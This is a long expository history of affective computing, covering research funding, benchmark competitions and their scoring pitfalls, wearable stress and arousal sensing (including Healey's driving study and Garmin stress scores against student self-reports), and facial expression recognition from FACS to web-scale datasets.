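Picard wrote in 2010 that HUMAINE had propelled European research ahead of American research, and that she had always wondered why the United States lagged so far behind. Most of her evidence concerns funders' willingness to take risks. The American grants she mentions each paid for a particular system and were not meant to bring a whole community together. The National Cancer Institute funded Marsella's program to teach coping strategies to mothers of children with cancer. The US Army Research Institute paid for adding emotion to Soar, a general computer model of thinking, and that project got Gratch interested in the subject. Money from the National Science Foundation came "much later", first for a tutoring program and then for autism technology.

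However, *Affective computing scholarship and the rise of China*, an analysis of 25 years of publications, found that the United States dominated the field in both research and citations from 1995 to 2015. That period includes all of HUMAINE and the eight years after it. But the analysis compared individual countries, so the European total could still have been larger than the American one. Many of the American citations may also be to Picard's book.

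American defence money had reached the study of emotion long before HUMAINE. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar note that Ekman and Friesen worked on basic emotions under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Budgets are hard to compare directly because CORDIS shows a contribution of zero euros for every HUMAINE participant, which must be a gap in the record. Picard was probably right that Europe did more to organise the field, but the citation figures suggest that Europe didn't produce more of the influential research.

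### Shared data and competitions

Datasets did at least as much as committees to bring the groups together. In a typical competition, organisers release recordings with emotion labels, withhold the labels for a test set, and rank teams by how well they predict the withheld labels. Speech researchers held an open competition in 2009, and others followed for video and combined signals. A specialist in faces and a specialist in language can enter the same contest and compare results without first agreeing on what an emotion is.

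Gratch's group helped create DAIC-WOZ, one of the most widely used collections, as part of a project on virtual interviewers. The collection contains more than 140 clinical interviews. Researchers now use it as a standard test for programs that look for signs of depression and to compare ways of combining different signals.

But a contest needs a correct answer for every recording and a final score, and a high score can mislead. In one call-centre study that Cowie and Schröder cite, only 42 of 13,187 utterances were clearly irritated. A program that always answered "not irritated" would have been right 99.7% of the time. Another team built a system that could tell angry speech from neutral speech, but it also classified happy speech as angry, so it had not really learned to recognise anger. A test with only angry and neutral recordings could not have revealed the problem.

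Scoring also favours research questions whose results are easy to compare. Programs that label clips are easy to rank, but affective loops are much harder, as are virtual humans whose wishful thinking should be believable. A student who needs a publishable result within a year therefore has an obvious reason to work on labelling clips.

Some researchers are trying to make the scoring less crude. In *Computational Affective Science* (2026), a collection of workshop papers, Emily Ohman and Anna Koufakou criticise taking the annotators' majority vote and treating disagreement as noise. They use the vote shares as the label instead. If three of five annotators chose "frustrated" and two chose "delighted", the label would be 60% frustrated and 40% delighted, and a program would score best by predicting that split. This preserves more information, but the label still describes what observers thought.

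### What 910 papers were about

The best evidence on what researchers chose to work on is *Expanding the Role of Affective Phenomena in Multimodal Interaction Research*, by Mathur, Matarić and Morency (2023). They searched 16,966 conference papers from ACII, the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction (ICMI), and two conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP. They kept the 910 papers, published between 1994 and 2022, whose title or abstract contained at least one of nine terms, such as "emotion", "affective" or "arousal".

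| Venue | Years searched | Papers searched | Affect-related papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACII | 2009–2022 | 786 | 547 | 70% |
| ICMI | 2002–2022 | 1,161 | 129 | 11% |
| ACL and EMNLP | 1979–2022 | 15,019 | 234 | 1.6% |

Mathur and colleagues sorted the papers into seven groups by main focus. Recognition accounted for 41%, expression for 9%, and work on both for 1%. Frameworks and psychological analysis made up 17%, tools and datasets 9%, and miscellaneous topics 17%. Only 52 papers, or 6%, used emotion to help a machine understand something else about people, such as their social behaviour or what they were thinking.

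Of those 52 papers, 29 used emotion as an additional input to a program, for example to predict deception, the course of a negotiation or the severity of depression. In another 13, a program learned to predict emotion as a side task to improve at its main task, such as detecting stress or sarcasm. The other ten treated emotion as a hidden state that helps explain what people do, much as Picard's hidden Markov model had. One of these ten was for tutoring systems.

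The 6% matters because a label is seldom useful on its own. Picard's piano teacher needs to know that a pupil is frustrated because frustrated pupils make mistakes and give up. Most of the papers only produced a label, but interest in going further was growing, with 54% of the 52 papers coming from the last four years of the survey. Mathur and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may prefer positive results, and that information about emotion may not help in every setting.

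The exact percentages depend on the method. Three fifths of the 910 papers came from ACII, and the survey left out ACII's first two meetings, the IEEE journal and the main conferences on speech, computer vision and human-computer interaction. Nearly a third of ACII's papers contained none of the search terms. Some may have had little to do with emotion, but the search could also have missed papers about "frustration" or "mood". Because each paper went into only one group, a study that recognised frustration and then used it to predict learning might have been counted only as recognition. The true share could well be higher than 6%, but probably not high enough to change the overall conclusion.

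### China, and the arrival of language models

China now produces the most affective computing papers, followed by the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany, according to a bibliometric study published in early 2024 and reported in Neuroscience News' *AI Tunes into Emotions*. Publications grew steadily until 2009 and rapidly from 2010 to 2019, then levelled off. *Affective computing scholarship and the rise of China* reports that China became the second most cited country only in 2016–2020, well after the first Beijing conference.

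Large language models may since have ended the plateau, at least in some areas. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews work that uses these models to help people track their own emotions. It found one paper from 2020–2022 and 25 from 2025, more than half of all the papers it reviewed up to June 2026.

Language models had become a topic at ACII by 2023. The workshop papers listed by researchr, a bibliography site, include *What's Next in Affective Modeling? Large Language Models* and a study, with Marsella as a co-author, that used appraisal theory to test how language models perceive emotion. Marsella and Gratch, who had spent years writing goals and judgements into EMA by hand, were now studying systems that had picked up some knowledge of emotion from text. Tak (2025), in *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025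 (Vienna)*, announced a paper with Gratch that examines the internal workings of language models to find out how they infer emotions. One annual competition series added a track in 2024 in which programs could describe emotions in any words, and in 2025 it made language models its theme while keeping a track with fixed categories.

The field has other new subjects besides language models. ACII's theme for 2025 was "Socially Responsible Affective Computing", and in its call for papers ACII cited the European Union's AI Act and asked the community to pay more attention to bias and accountability. AAAC's *ACII 2026* call announced the theme "Emotions beyond borders: Multicultural Affective Computing" for the meeting in Puebla, Mexico.

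Psychologists are still involved. In March 2026 Gratch and the psychologist Jeffrey Girard organised the Society for Affective Science's *Affective Computing Pre-Conference* (2026). Carlos Busso, an engineer who works on emotional speech, and the psychologist Kristen Lindquist gave keynotes. One short talk was titled "The Universal Smile is Person-Specific".

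## Sensing arousal from the body with wearables

When Picard told Jerome Kagan that she wanted to measure emotion in daily life, researchers had already been studying skin conductance for about a century. But they lacked a way to record it from somebody who was walking around, and a way to tell emotion apart from everything else that makes people sweat. Engineers have more or less solved the recording problem, but separating emotion from the effects of climbing stairs, drinking coffee and warm weather has proved much harder.

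### Sweat and heartbeats

Skin conducts electricity better when its sweat glands fill with salty fluid. To measure this, a device passes a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or the sole of the foot. Picard's doctoral student Jennifer Healey puts the skin's usual resistance at about a million ohms in her thesis, *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology* (Healey, 2000). Conductance is the inverse of resistance, so this equals about one microsiemens.

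Skin conductance drifts slowly over minutes, with brief peaks on top of this changing level. A peak starts a second or more after its trigger, climbs quickly and fades slowly. Healey's software looked for stretches where conductance rose faster than 0.093 microsiemens per second. It then searched backwards for the start of the rise and forwards for the top, and took the difference in height as the size of the peak. If a new peak started before the last one had faded, the software measured it from the start of the new rise.

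A sudden noise, a change in the lighting or just a thought can cause a peak. When Healey tested a subject with bursts of noise, some peaks appeared before she had played anything. Larger bursts did not consistently produce larger peaks, partly because people react less to a sound they have already heard.

The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands and is active in both rage and joy. Skin conductance, which increases with sweating, is therefore a good sign of arousal but a poor sign of which emotion somebody has. In laboratory studies, it rises with people's ratings of arousal. A 1983 study by Ekman and two colleagues found a large rise in skin conductance during both fright and disgust. Heart rate fell in disgust but not in fright, so measuring it as well might distinguish the two.

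The heart can be measured electrically, with electrodes on the chest, or optically. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and detects the change in reflection as each beat pushes blood through. Either method gives the heart rate, but the gaps between beats contain more information. Here are two invented sets of four gaps, in milliseconds:

- 800, 860, 790, 850
- 820, 830, 822, 828

Both hearts average 825 milliseconds between beats, or about 73 beats a minute, so a heart rate display would show no difference between them. A common measure of heart rate variability takes the differences between neighbouring gaps, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is about 64 milliseconds for the first heart and 8 for the second.

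Heart rate variability is useful because two branches of the nervous system adjust the heart at different speeds. The sympathetic branch can produce only slow fluctuations, below about 0.1 cycles per second, whereas the calming parasympathetic branch can produce both slow and fast ones. In *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, Healey and Picard (2005) therefore divided the strength of the slow fluctuations by that of the fast ones, expecting the ratio to rise with stress. They calculated the ratio over five minutes, the recommended period, so it cannot identify a moment of alarm.

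Heart rate carries a little information about valence. In one picture-viewing experiment that Healey describes, a brief slowing of the heart was related to how pleasant the picture was, but averaging over ten seconds would have hidden it. The experimenters knew exactly when each picture appeared, whereas a watch has no record of when its wearer encounters a stimulus.

### Coffee, coughing and stairs

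Healey tried recording a normal day with a computer in a satchel and sensors on the fingers, shoulder and chest. At 9:30 the wearer's skin conductance rose sharply, and the note for that time was "coffee". The rise could have come from an emotion, the caffeine, movement or the pressure of the cup on the electrodes. The shoulder sensor recorded high muscle tension that morning, most likely because the satchel was hanging from that shoulder.

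She then measured the effect of ordinary movements in five people. One person's hand sensor came off, so the conductance figures cover four.

| Activity | Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | Rise in hand conductance (microsiemens) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 15–22 | 0.2–10.6 |
| Walking | 19–28 | 0.8–14.3 |
| Jogging on the spot | 61–87 | 2.2–16.1 |
| Coughing | 15–54 | 2.1–11.0 |

In the two laboratory studies of emotion that Healey used for comparison, the largest changes were 8 beats per minute in heart rate and 0.6 microsiemens in skin conductance. So standing up raised everyone's heart rate by more than the strongest emotional effect in those studies, and a coughing fit could be mistaken for terror. Heat causes similar confusion because it makes people sweat and their hearts beat faster.

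A motion sensor helps, because software can ignore heart readings taken while the wearer is running. But people often move because of an emotion, so ignoring every reading taken during movement would lose the data from many arguments. Healey instead chose situations in which people sit down.

### Eight emotions in one person

The best-known early result comes from *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (Picard, Vyzas and Healey, 2001). The system it describes used four body signals to identify which of eight emotional states a person was in, and was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

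According to the thesis, Healey was the only subject. Over 32 days she sat in an office with sensors for skin conductance, pulse, breathing and jaw muscle tension, and went through Clynes's sequence: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. Each lasted three to five minutes, and she pressed a finger sensor in time with soft clicks, as Clynes's subjects had. She brought on the feelings with a fixed set of mental images, such as a particular person for anger, Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" for joy, and a typewriter with no ribbon for no emotion.

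Equipment failures left 20 complete sessions, or 160 episodes. Elias Vyzas combined Healey's eleven features with 29 others and used an algorithm to pick the most useful ones. The best version got 130 episodes right. Its mistakes fit what skin and heart signals can be expected to show. For example, it labelled four of the twenty grief episodes as joy, which is also strongly arousing. With Healey's own features, a simpler classifier separated high from low arousal about 84% of the time, but when it sorted negative emotions from positive ones, it recognised only half of the negative ones.

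Day-to-day variation was a serious problem. Picard and colleagues found that the body's signals for different emotions on the same day tended to be more alike than those for the same emotion on different days. Healey corrected for part of this by scaling each skin conductance reading to the range between the lowest and highest readings of that day's session. A live device could not do that, because the highest reading might still be to come.

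The experiment shows that one person's deliberately produced states can have distinguishable patterns over several weeks. It doesn't show that anybody else has the same patterns, or that Healey's real anger looked like the anger she produced on request. She pointed out that people may not clench their jaws as hard when they are angry outside a laboratory. She was also not a typical subject, because she was developing the features, although she could not see the signals during the sessions. The emotions always came in the same order, with anger second and reverence last, so anything that drifted over half an hour of sitting still, such as skin conductance or boredom, could have helped the classifier.

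### Three levels of stress on one route

For the driving study, Healey and Picard put a computer and three cameras in a Volvo estate car. Nine drivers made 27 trips around Boston, with three driving seven times each. They sat in the parked car with their eyes closed for fifteen minutes, drove through busy city streets, took the motorway out and back, returned through the city and rested again. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, shoulder muscle activity, and skin conductance on one hand and one foot.

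The researchers assumed that stress was low at rest, medium on the motorway and high in the city, and the drivers' questionnaire answers supported this. From 24 complete recordings they took 112 five-minute segments and described each with 22 features. As in the smile experiment, they tested a classifier on one held-back segment at a time. It classified 109 correctly, or about 97%. It mistook two motorway segments for city and one city segment for motorway, but identified every rest segment correctly.

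This is stronger evidence than the eight-emotion result. Each condition came up twice, in mirrored order, so slow drift is less likely to explain the score. The classifier also worked on new people. In an earlier analysis for the thesis, Healey left out one frequent driver at a time, then all the one-time drivers together, and trained on the rest. Accuracy on the drivers left out was 90% to 97%.

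But the labels describe the road rather than the driver's stress. Resting with closed eyes differs from driving in more than stress, and city driving involves more steering and braking than motorway driving. Healey tested how much movement mattered by giving the classifier only the shoulder muscle signal, and it still got 69% right, about twice what guessing would achieve. However, when she removed the muscle and breathing features from a harder test with four stress levels, accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.4%. The remaining skin and heart signals clearly held most of the useful information, though movement affects them too.

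One driver spent the second rest period badly needing a toilet. Under the road-based labels, this still counted as a low-stress period. The agitation was visible in a separate measure, for which two people watched the videos and counted signs of stress second by second, such as turns, glances and bumps in the road. Skin conductance followed this count best, though many of the signs counted were themselves movements. In the thesis, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.85 on fourteen of sixteen drives, but only 0.13 on one and slightly negative on another.

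Data from a single route cannot show whether the classifier would recognise an anxious driver on an empty motorway or a relaxed one in heavy traffic. In those cases, a stress detector would provide information that a map couldn't. The uses that Healey and Picard proposed, such as sending phone calls to voicemail when the driver is under strain, would work quite well with a system that detected only difficult driving, whatever the driver was feeling. Healey later released the recordings as a public dataset, *Stress Recognition in Automobile Drivers* (2008), so other researchers could test their methods on the same drives.

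### From satchels to wristbands

Healey called the satchel system more "tote-able" than wearable. Her group also tried silver rings and an electrode-lined shoe insole for skin conductance, an earring that measured the pulse, and a breathing sensor that would fit into a sports bra. The prototypes were fragile. The earring lost the pulse whenever the wearer turned their head. *Monitoring stress with a wrist device using context* (2017) takes Healey and Picard's 2005 study as the starting point and describes the field's later move towards more comfortable sensors and less controlled settings.

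Picard's group then put skin conductance, temperature and motion sensors into a stretchy wristband, which Affectiva sold as the Q Sensor. Jodie, the autistic woman in Picard's memoir, was wearing one at a retreat when the organisers delayed her talk from 8:00 to 8:30. She was upset and began to pace. She told her friend she thought pacing was helping, but he said it wasn't, and she was unsure, so she stopped. She then made the repetitive movements that many autistic people call "stimming" until the event began. Her skin conductance had fallen while she paced, but it rose while she stimmed and peaked during the talk.

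Her friend changed his mind when he saw the graph, and the next morning Picard saw Jodie pacing without him interfering. This is a good case for such devices. Jodie had a question about her own body that she could not answer with confidence, the answer was immediately useful to her, and she chose to show her friend the data. The result is more striking because walking normally raises skin conductance, as Healey measured.

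This evidence comes from only one evening. The stimming came after the pacing and closer to the talk, so her arousal might have risen whatever she was doing. The friend's reaction is also uncomfortable, because Jodie had already told him that pacing helped and he believed the wristband instead of her. Picard concludes that objective information about emotions "carries much more power than self-reported subjective feelings". Here the data supported Jodie, but if the line had gone up while she paced, her friend would presumably have kept telling her to stop.

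Affectiva later dropped the Q Sensor to concentrate on software for reading faces. Picard also co-founded Empatica, whose E4 wristband recorded skin conductance, pulse, temperature and movement for researchers. Empatica's best-known product, however, is the Embrace watch for people with epilepsy. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it to detect generalised tonic-clonic seizures, in which a person loses consciousness and the whole body stiffens and jerks. The watch alerts a carer when it detects rhythmic shaking together with a surge in skin conductance.

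Seizure detection uses much the same sensors as emotion recognition but is far easier to validate. A patient in a hospital epilepsy unit can wear the watch while a camera films them and electrodes on the scalp record their brain activity. Neurologists then mark when each seizure began and ended without looking at the watch data. The manufacturer can count the seizures its device missed and the false alarms it raised, and a family can decide whether one false alarm a week is worth it. Neurologists cannot mark the start and end of frustration on a brain recording in the same way, so researchers have to ask the wearer, whose answer is uncertain, or infer the emotion from the situation, as Healey and Picard did.

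### Stress scores on a watch

Fitbit, Garmin and Samsung all sell consumer watches that report stress. Some Fitbit models measure skin conductance with electrodes, while Garmin and Samsung rely on heart data. Garmin's score runs from 0 to 100, where 25 or below counts as rest and anything above 75 as high stress. The watch updates the score every three minutes using heart rate, heart rate variability and movement. Firstbeat, the company that owns the algorithm, has published a description of it, but not in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

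The largest test of the score comes from a Leiden University project on predicting depression. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 781 students, 730 of whom provided enough data on stress. The students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. Four times a day, they were prompted on their phones to rate their agreement with "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each answer with the average watch score in the surrounding half hour.

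The results are standardised slopes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that when one measure rises by one standard deviation, the other does too.

| What the student reported | What the watch measured | Standardised slope |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "Body battery", an energy score | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |

The slope for tiredness should be negative, since a tired student should have a low battery score. For stress, the watch score would rise by an average of about three points out of 100 if a student went from the lowest answer to the highest. Between the morning and midday questions, it rose by almost nineteen points regardless of how stressed the student felt. The slopes also varied a lot between students. If they follow the bell curve that the researchers assumed, the watch score moved in the wrong direction for about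 a third of the students.

Siepe and colleagues tried fifteen ways of lining up the watch data with the answers, and the link was weak in all of them. This should not have been a great surprise, because a 1996 study described in Healey's thesis had found no correlation between heart rate and mood. In that study, two psychologists prompted people 71 times in a week to report their mood while a device recorded their heart rate. The psychologists suspected that heart rate mostly reflected physical movement.

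One explanation is that the watch detects arousal while the student reports distress. According to Android Authority, Eiko Fried, who supervised the Leiden study, said his own Garmin registered stress when he was at the gym and when catching up with an old friend at a wedding. Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren't That Good at Measuring Stress* quotes Garmin's acknowledgement on its website that public speaking and running upstairs can both make the heart race, for fundamentally different reasons. Siepe and colleagues also cite a study in which the same model of watch showed raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Their bodies were probably under strain, so the score may have been right in that sense.

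The scores and the answers also had problems. About 57% of stress scores fell in the resting range, with a cluster at exactly 25, its upper limit. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. The students' average answer was only 2.4 out of 7, and the project had excluded people with moderate or severe depression, so there was little stress to detect. A single question is also a crude measure. The link was even weaker among students who took part in summer, but the links for tiredness and sleep were stronger in the same groups, which is evidence against heat as the cause.

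These problems could hide a moderate relationship, but probably not a strong one. The same watches and similar one-line questions produced a sleep result ten times as large, even though hours of sleep and quality of sleep are different things. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that, of the body measures tested, plain heart rate had the strongest link with self-reported stress, while Garmin's score had only marginal value for predicting it. Garmin's processing may therefore lose some of what the sensor picks up.

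People can still learn about their bodies from the scores, for example by noticing that their score stays high after drinking alcohol. The scores become a problem when researchers or employers use them instead of asking people how they feel. Leiden University (2025) quotes one of the team as saying that "there's no such thing as objective data", because every measurement has errors and gaps. The team member also said that combining a watch with self-reports would give a better picture than the watch alone.

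Newer systems add more devices. *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that researchers have built an AI assistant that uses data from smartwatches, phones and earbuds to detect changes in a person's emotional state and offer more personal mental-health support. A phone could supply some of the context that Healey's wearer had to type in by hand, such as being at a gym or a wedding. Researchers would still need to check the assistant's conclusions against what users say they feel at the time, as the Leiden team did with the watch. Mistakes would also matter more, because people can ignore a number on their wrist more easily than an assistant that responds as if they are upset.

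## Reading faces with cameras

It is hard to tell from skin and heart signals whether an aroused person is furious or delighted, but the face seemed to show the difference. A camera also needs no electrodes, works from across a room and is already built into most laptops and phones. Researchers took about 25 years to turn camera images into names of emotions, and the recognition scores they reported in that time depended heavily on whose faces they used and who had labelled them.

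### One smile, coded by hand

A coder trained in FACS codes a photograph of a broad smile by listing the raised cheeks (unit 6), the raised lip corners (unit 12) and the parted lips (unit 25). The coder also adds letters for the strength of the movements, from A for a trace to E for the maximum, so the full code might be 6C+12D+25.

Rosenberg explains in *FACS Background* that coders describe movements and do not judge emotion. She trains coders and wrote a book about FACS with Ekman, yet she thinks most facial behaviour probably does not express an internal state. Naming an emotion requires a further rule, such as the one that equates units 6 and 12 with happiness. Ekman and his colleagues compiled these rules in separate dictionaries. A second coder can check the movements, but not the rule, by watching the video again.

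FACS separates facial movement from emotion because an earlier scheme had linked the two. In 1971 Ekman, Friesen and Tomkins matched areas of the face directly to six emotions, relying largely on their own intuitions. According to *Labels and Emotions*, they checked their ideas by looking in a mirror and at each other. In 1978 FACS replaced their scheme with a list of 44 units based on anatomy.

Coding facial movements by hand is very slow. Rosenberg puts the average at 100 minutes of work for one minute of video. In 1992 Ekman estimated an hour, after about 100 hours of training. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* gives 15 to 20 minutes. The time varies with how much the face moves and how much detail the coder records. That paper's study filmed 40 people, each during ten painful stimuli of five seconds, for a total of about 33 minutes. Coding this video would take 8 to 11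 hours at the paper's own rate and about 56 hours at Rosenberg's.

Ekman gave his estimate in a report to the US National Science Foundation on a meeting between emotion researchers and computer scientists. The report explained how a neural network could learn to tell men from women in pictures of 30 by 30 pixels, using only the 900 brightness values, and suggested that the same method might work for action units. The participants lacked a large shared collection of faces that had already been coded.

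### Measuring movement

The recognisers of the early 1990s mostly measured motion. Their basic tool was optical flow, which compares two successive video frames and estimates where each small patch of the picture has moved. In a smile, the patches at the corners of the mouth move up and outwards.

In *Recognizing human facial expressions from long image sequences using optical flow*, Yacoob and Davis (1996) used optical flow to recognize six expressions and blinking. A person first placed six rectangles on the face by hand. The software then reduced the motion inside them to eight directions and compared the result with simplified FACS rules. Essa reports in *Coding, Analysis, Interpretation, and Recognition of Facial Expressions* that this method and a later version were right about 90% of the time on 105 expressions.

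At MIT, Irfan Essa and Alex Pentland thought FACS was a poor basis for software because it cannot record timing. They fitted a three-dimensional mesh with simulated skin and muscles to the face, and calculated which muscle contractions would have produced the observed flow. In one smile, the muscles around the eyes showed a burst of activity about three frames, or a tenth of a second, after the first muscle group peaked. A coder who looked only at the finished smile would miss that delay.

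Their system identified the expression people had been asked to make 98% of the time, but the test consisted of 52 sequences from eight people. Some of them could not make a sad face, so the researchers dropped sadness from the study. Essa was open about the limits, writing that the team was for the moment "more interested in measuring facial motion and not human emotion".

Head movements also caused errors in the early systems. Black and Yacoob (1997) dealt with this in *Recognizing Facial Expressions in Image Sequences Using Local Parameterized Models* by treating the face as a flat plate. The software estimated how the plate had moved, subtracted that motion, and described the remaining motion of the eyes, brows and mouth with six or seven numbers for each. One of the mouth's numbers measured curvature, which increases at the start of a smile.

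They tested the system on 40 volunteers in a laboratory and then on 36 clips from talk shows, news, films and commercials. In the laboratory it recognised 135 of 145 expressions, or 93%. On the clips it recognised 51 of 59, or 86%. In each setting it also reported eight expressions that were not there. Subtracting these false alarms widens the gap, lowering the scores to 88% and 73%.

Talking caused much of the problem. Black and Yacoob had asked their volunteers not to speak, but people on television speak most of the time, and the software often classified an opening mouth as a smile. The clips were otherwise an easy test. The researchers chose ones with clear emotional behaviour, and 37 of the 59 expressions were happy, so a program that labelled every expression happy would have scored 63%. Some of the people shown were also film actors, including the one who played Mozart in *Amadeus*.

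The software was also still slower than a human coder. It took about two minutes to process one frame, so a minute of video took 60 hours, 36 times as long as Rosenberg's human coder needed.

### Posed faces and their labels

In 2000, a group at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh gave researchers a shared collection, the Cohn-Kanade dataset, which became one of the most widely used tests in the field. Its creators later pointed out that the emotion labels were flawed because they recorded the expression the experimenter had requested, not necessarily the one the participant made.

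*The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) aimed to fix this. The new version has 593 posed sequences from 123 people, each running from a neutral face to the peak of an expression. Certified coders recorded the action units at the peak. A second coder checked about 15% of the sequences, and the two agreed well (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

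The researchers then turned the codes into emotions in three steps. They compared each sequence with a table of typical combinations from the FACS manual. Next they looked at any extra movements and decided whether these fitted the emotion. A lowered brow was acceptable in disgust, for instance, but ruled out surprise. Finally they watched the clip to see whether it looked like the emotion in question. Only 327 sequences passed. (Participants had also performed single action units, so not all the others were failed attempts at an emotion.)

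The software tracked 68 points on the face and the texture of the skin. The researchers tested it on one person at a time, leaving that person's data out of the training set.

| Emotion | Main movements required | Sequences | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Lip corners pulled up (12) | 69 | 100% |
| Surprise | Brows raised (1+2), or upper eyelids slightly raised (5) | 83 | 96% |
| Disgust | Nose wrinkled (9) or upper lip raised (10) | 59 | 95% |
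| Contempt | Dimple at the corner of the mouth (14) | 18 | 84% |
| Anger | Lips tightened and pressed together (23+24) | 45 | 75% |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised, brows lowered and lip corners down (1+4+15), or deepened folds beside the nose (11) | 28 | 68% |
| Fear | Brows raised and drawn together (1+2+4) | 25 | 65% |

The rule for happiness requires only unit 12, raised lip corners, so the raised cheeks are optional. The perfect score therefore means that the software could find raised lip corners in faces that people had selected for having them and looking happy. That is a technical achievement, but nobody had asked the participants how they felt, and there would have been little point in asking because they were following instructions.

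Human observers also find some posed faces hard to read. Lucey and colleagues cite a study of a different set of photographs in which people identified 93% of the happy faces but only 43% of the fearful ones.

The researchers gave the software information it would not have in a shop or a car. They marked the face by hand in certain key frames. Every sequence began with a neutral face, which the software subtracted from the later frames so that it only had to interpret the change. A camera in a shop has no neutral image of each customer, and some people's mouths turn down at the corners even when they are content.

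### When nobody asked for the smile

CK+ also contains a small set of unposed faces. While making the original recordings, the researchers noticed that many participants smiled at the experimenter between tasks. They kept 122 of these smiles, from 66 people, and showed them to groups of 10 to 17 viewers, who labeled each smile as amused, embarrassed, nervous, polite or something else. A smile received a firm label if at least half the viewers chose that label and no more than a quarter chose any other.

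By this test, 23 smiles looked polite, 19 amused, 11 embarrassed or nervous, and one fit another category. The other 68, more than half, had no clear label. A rule that maps unit 12 to "happy" would have put nearly all 122 in one category.

A textbook chapter by Tian and others gives a more general reason to expect trouble outside the laboratory. Most systems look for a few standard expressions, which are fairly rare in everyday life. People more often show emotion through subtle changes in one part of the face.

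The first serious attempt to measure spontaneous expressions automatically came in 2000 and 2001, according to the *Feasibility Study* by the Machine Perception Laboratory (MPLab) at the University of California, San Diego. MPLab and the Carnegie Mellon group tried to classify a few facial movements in videos of 20 people whom Ekman and a colleague had earlier filmed in a mock crime experiment. In *Automatic Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Behavior*, Bartlett, Braathen and colleagues (2001) hoped that automating the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) could revolutionize the study of facial expression.

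A panel that included Ekman and Yacoob reviewed the results and concluded that a fully automatic system was a realistic goal for 2010. Such a system would need 400 to 800 minutes of coded, spontaneous video from at least 200 people. At Rosenberg's rate, coding that much video would take about 670 to 1,330 hours.

The forecast was too optimistic. In 2010 Lucey and colleagues were still marking frames by hand, and they estimated that a robust system would need at least 5,000 to 10,000 examples of each movement. Their dataset had 111 examples of unit 12 and 33 of unit 11.

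### El Kaliouby's mind-reading machines

During her doctorate at Cambridge under Peter Robinson, the Egyptian computer scientist Rana el Kaliouby focused instead on mental states common among people using a computer, who are often confused or deep in thought but rarely terrified or disgusted. In *Real-Time Inference of Complex Mental States from Facial Expressions and Head Gestures*, she and Robinson describe a system that infers six such states: agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure.

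The system works on three levels. The lowest tracks points on the face and the angle of the head, and picks out brief actions such as a raised lip corner or a downward tilt. The middle level combines these into longer displays, such as a smile or a nod. The top level is a dynamic Bayesian network, a relative of Picard's hidden Markov model, which updates the probability of each mental state as displays accumulate. Several nods in a row would raise the probability of agreement. El Kaliouby and Robinson used head movement as evidence of mental state, whereas Black and Yacoob had tried to subtract it to see the expression.

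El Kaliouby and Robinson took their examples from *Mind Reading*, a DVD of actors performing hundreds of mental states. The Autism Research Centre at Cambridge had produced it to help people learn to recognise those states. In *Mind-reading machines*, El Kaliouby and Robinson also compare their software to the human ability to work out what others think and feel, which many autistic people find difficult.

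Robinson (2007) reports the results in a talk with the same title, *Mind-reading machines*. The team took 174 clips from the DVD, but the face tracker failed on ten. The other 164 show 30 actors and last about five seconds each. Tested on one held-back clip at a time, the system chose the right state out of six 77% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. However, the same actor could appear in both the training clips and the test clip, which makes the task easier than judging a stranger.

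The team also filmed 16 delegates at a computer vision conference acting out all six states, and showed the 96 clips to a panel of 18 people. The software did about as well as the panel. This was a better test because the software had not been trained on footage of the delegates, who were not trained actors. They were still acting, though it is hard to see how anyone could have established the true answer for a state like "thinking" from an unposed video.

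The team showed the system to the public at the Royal Society's summer exhibitions in 2006. The University of Cambridge's *Facial affect inference* also lists an early experiment that used a car simulator to monitor drivers. El Kaliouby then moved to Picard's group at MIT, where she worked on an "emotional hearing aid", a pair of glasses with a camera that would tell an autistic wearer how the other person in a conversation seemed to be reacting.

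### Hundreds of thousands of faces from the web

A few hundred clips were enough for methods in which researchers chose the features. Deep neural networks learn their own features and usually need far more examples, which the web could supply.

In 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues organised a contest using FER-2013, a dataset of 35,887 small pictures of faces that they had collected by searching Google for words connected with emotion. The winning network sorted 71% of the test pictures correctly into seven categories, compared with about 65% for people.

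AffectNet, which Ali Mollahosseini, Behzad Hasani and Mohammad Mahoor released in 2017, was much larger. They typed 1,250 emotion-related phrases in six languages into three search engines and collected about a million faces. Twelve annotators labelled about 440,000 of them, usually one annotator per picture. When two annotators labelled the same 36,000 pictures, they chose the same category only 61% of the time.

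These scores are lower than the 98% and 100% of the laboratory tests because the task was harder, not because the software had got worse. The photographs varied in lighting, angle and age of subject, and nobody had removed the ambiguous ones. The labels also limited the scores. If two annotators agree on three pictures in five, a program cannot match either of them much more often than that unless it learns one annotator's habits.

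Web pictures may be no more spontaneous than laboratory ones. People smile for holiday photographs because somebody is holding up a camera, and a search for "angry man" tends to return pictures of models paid to act angry.

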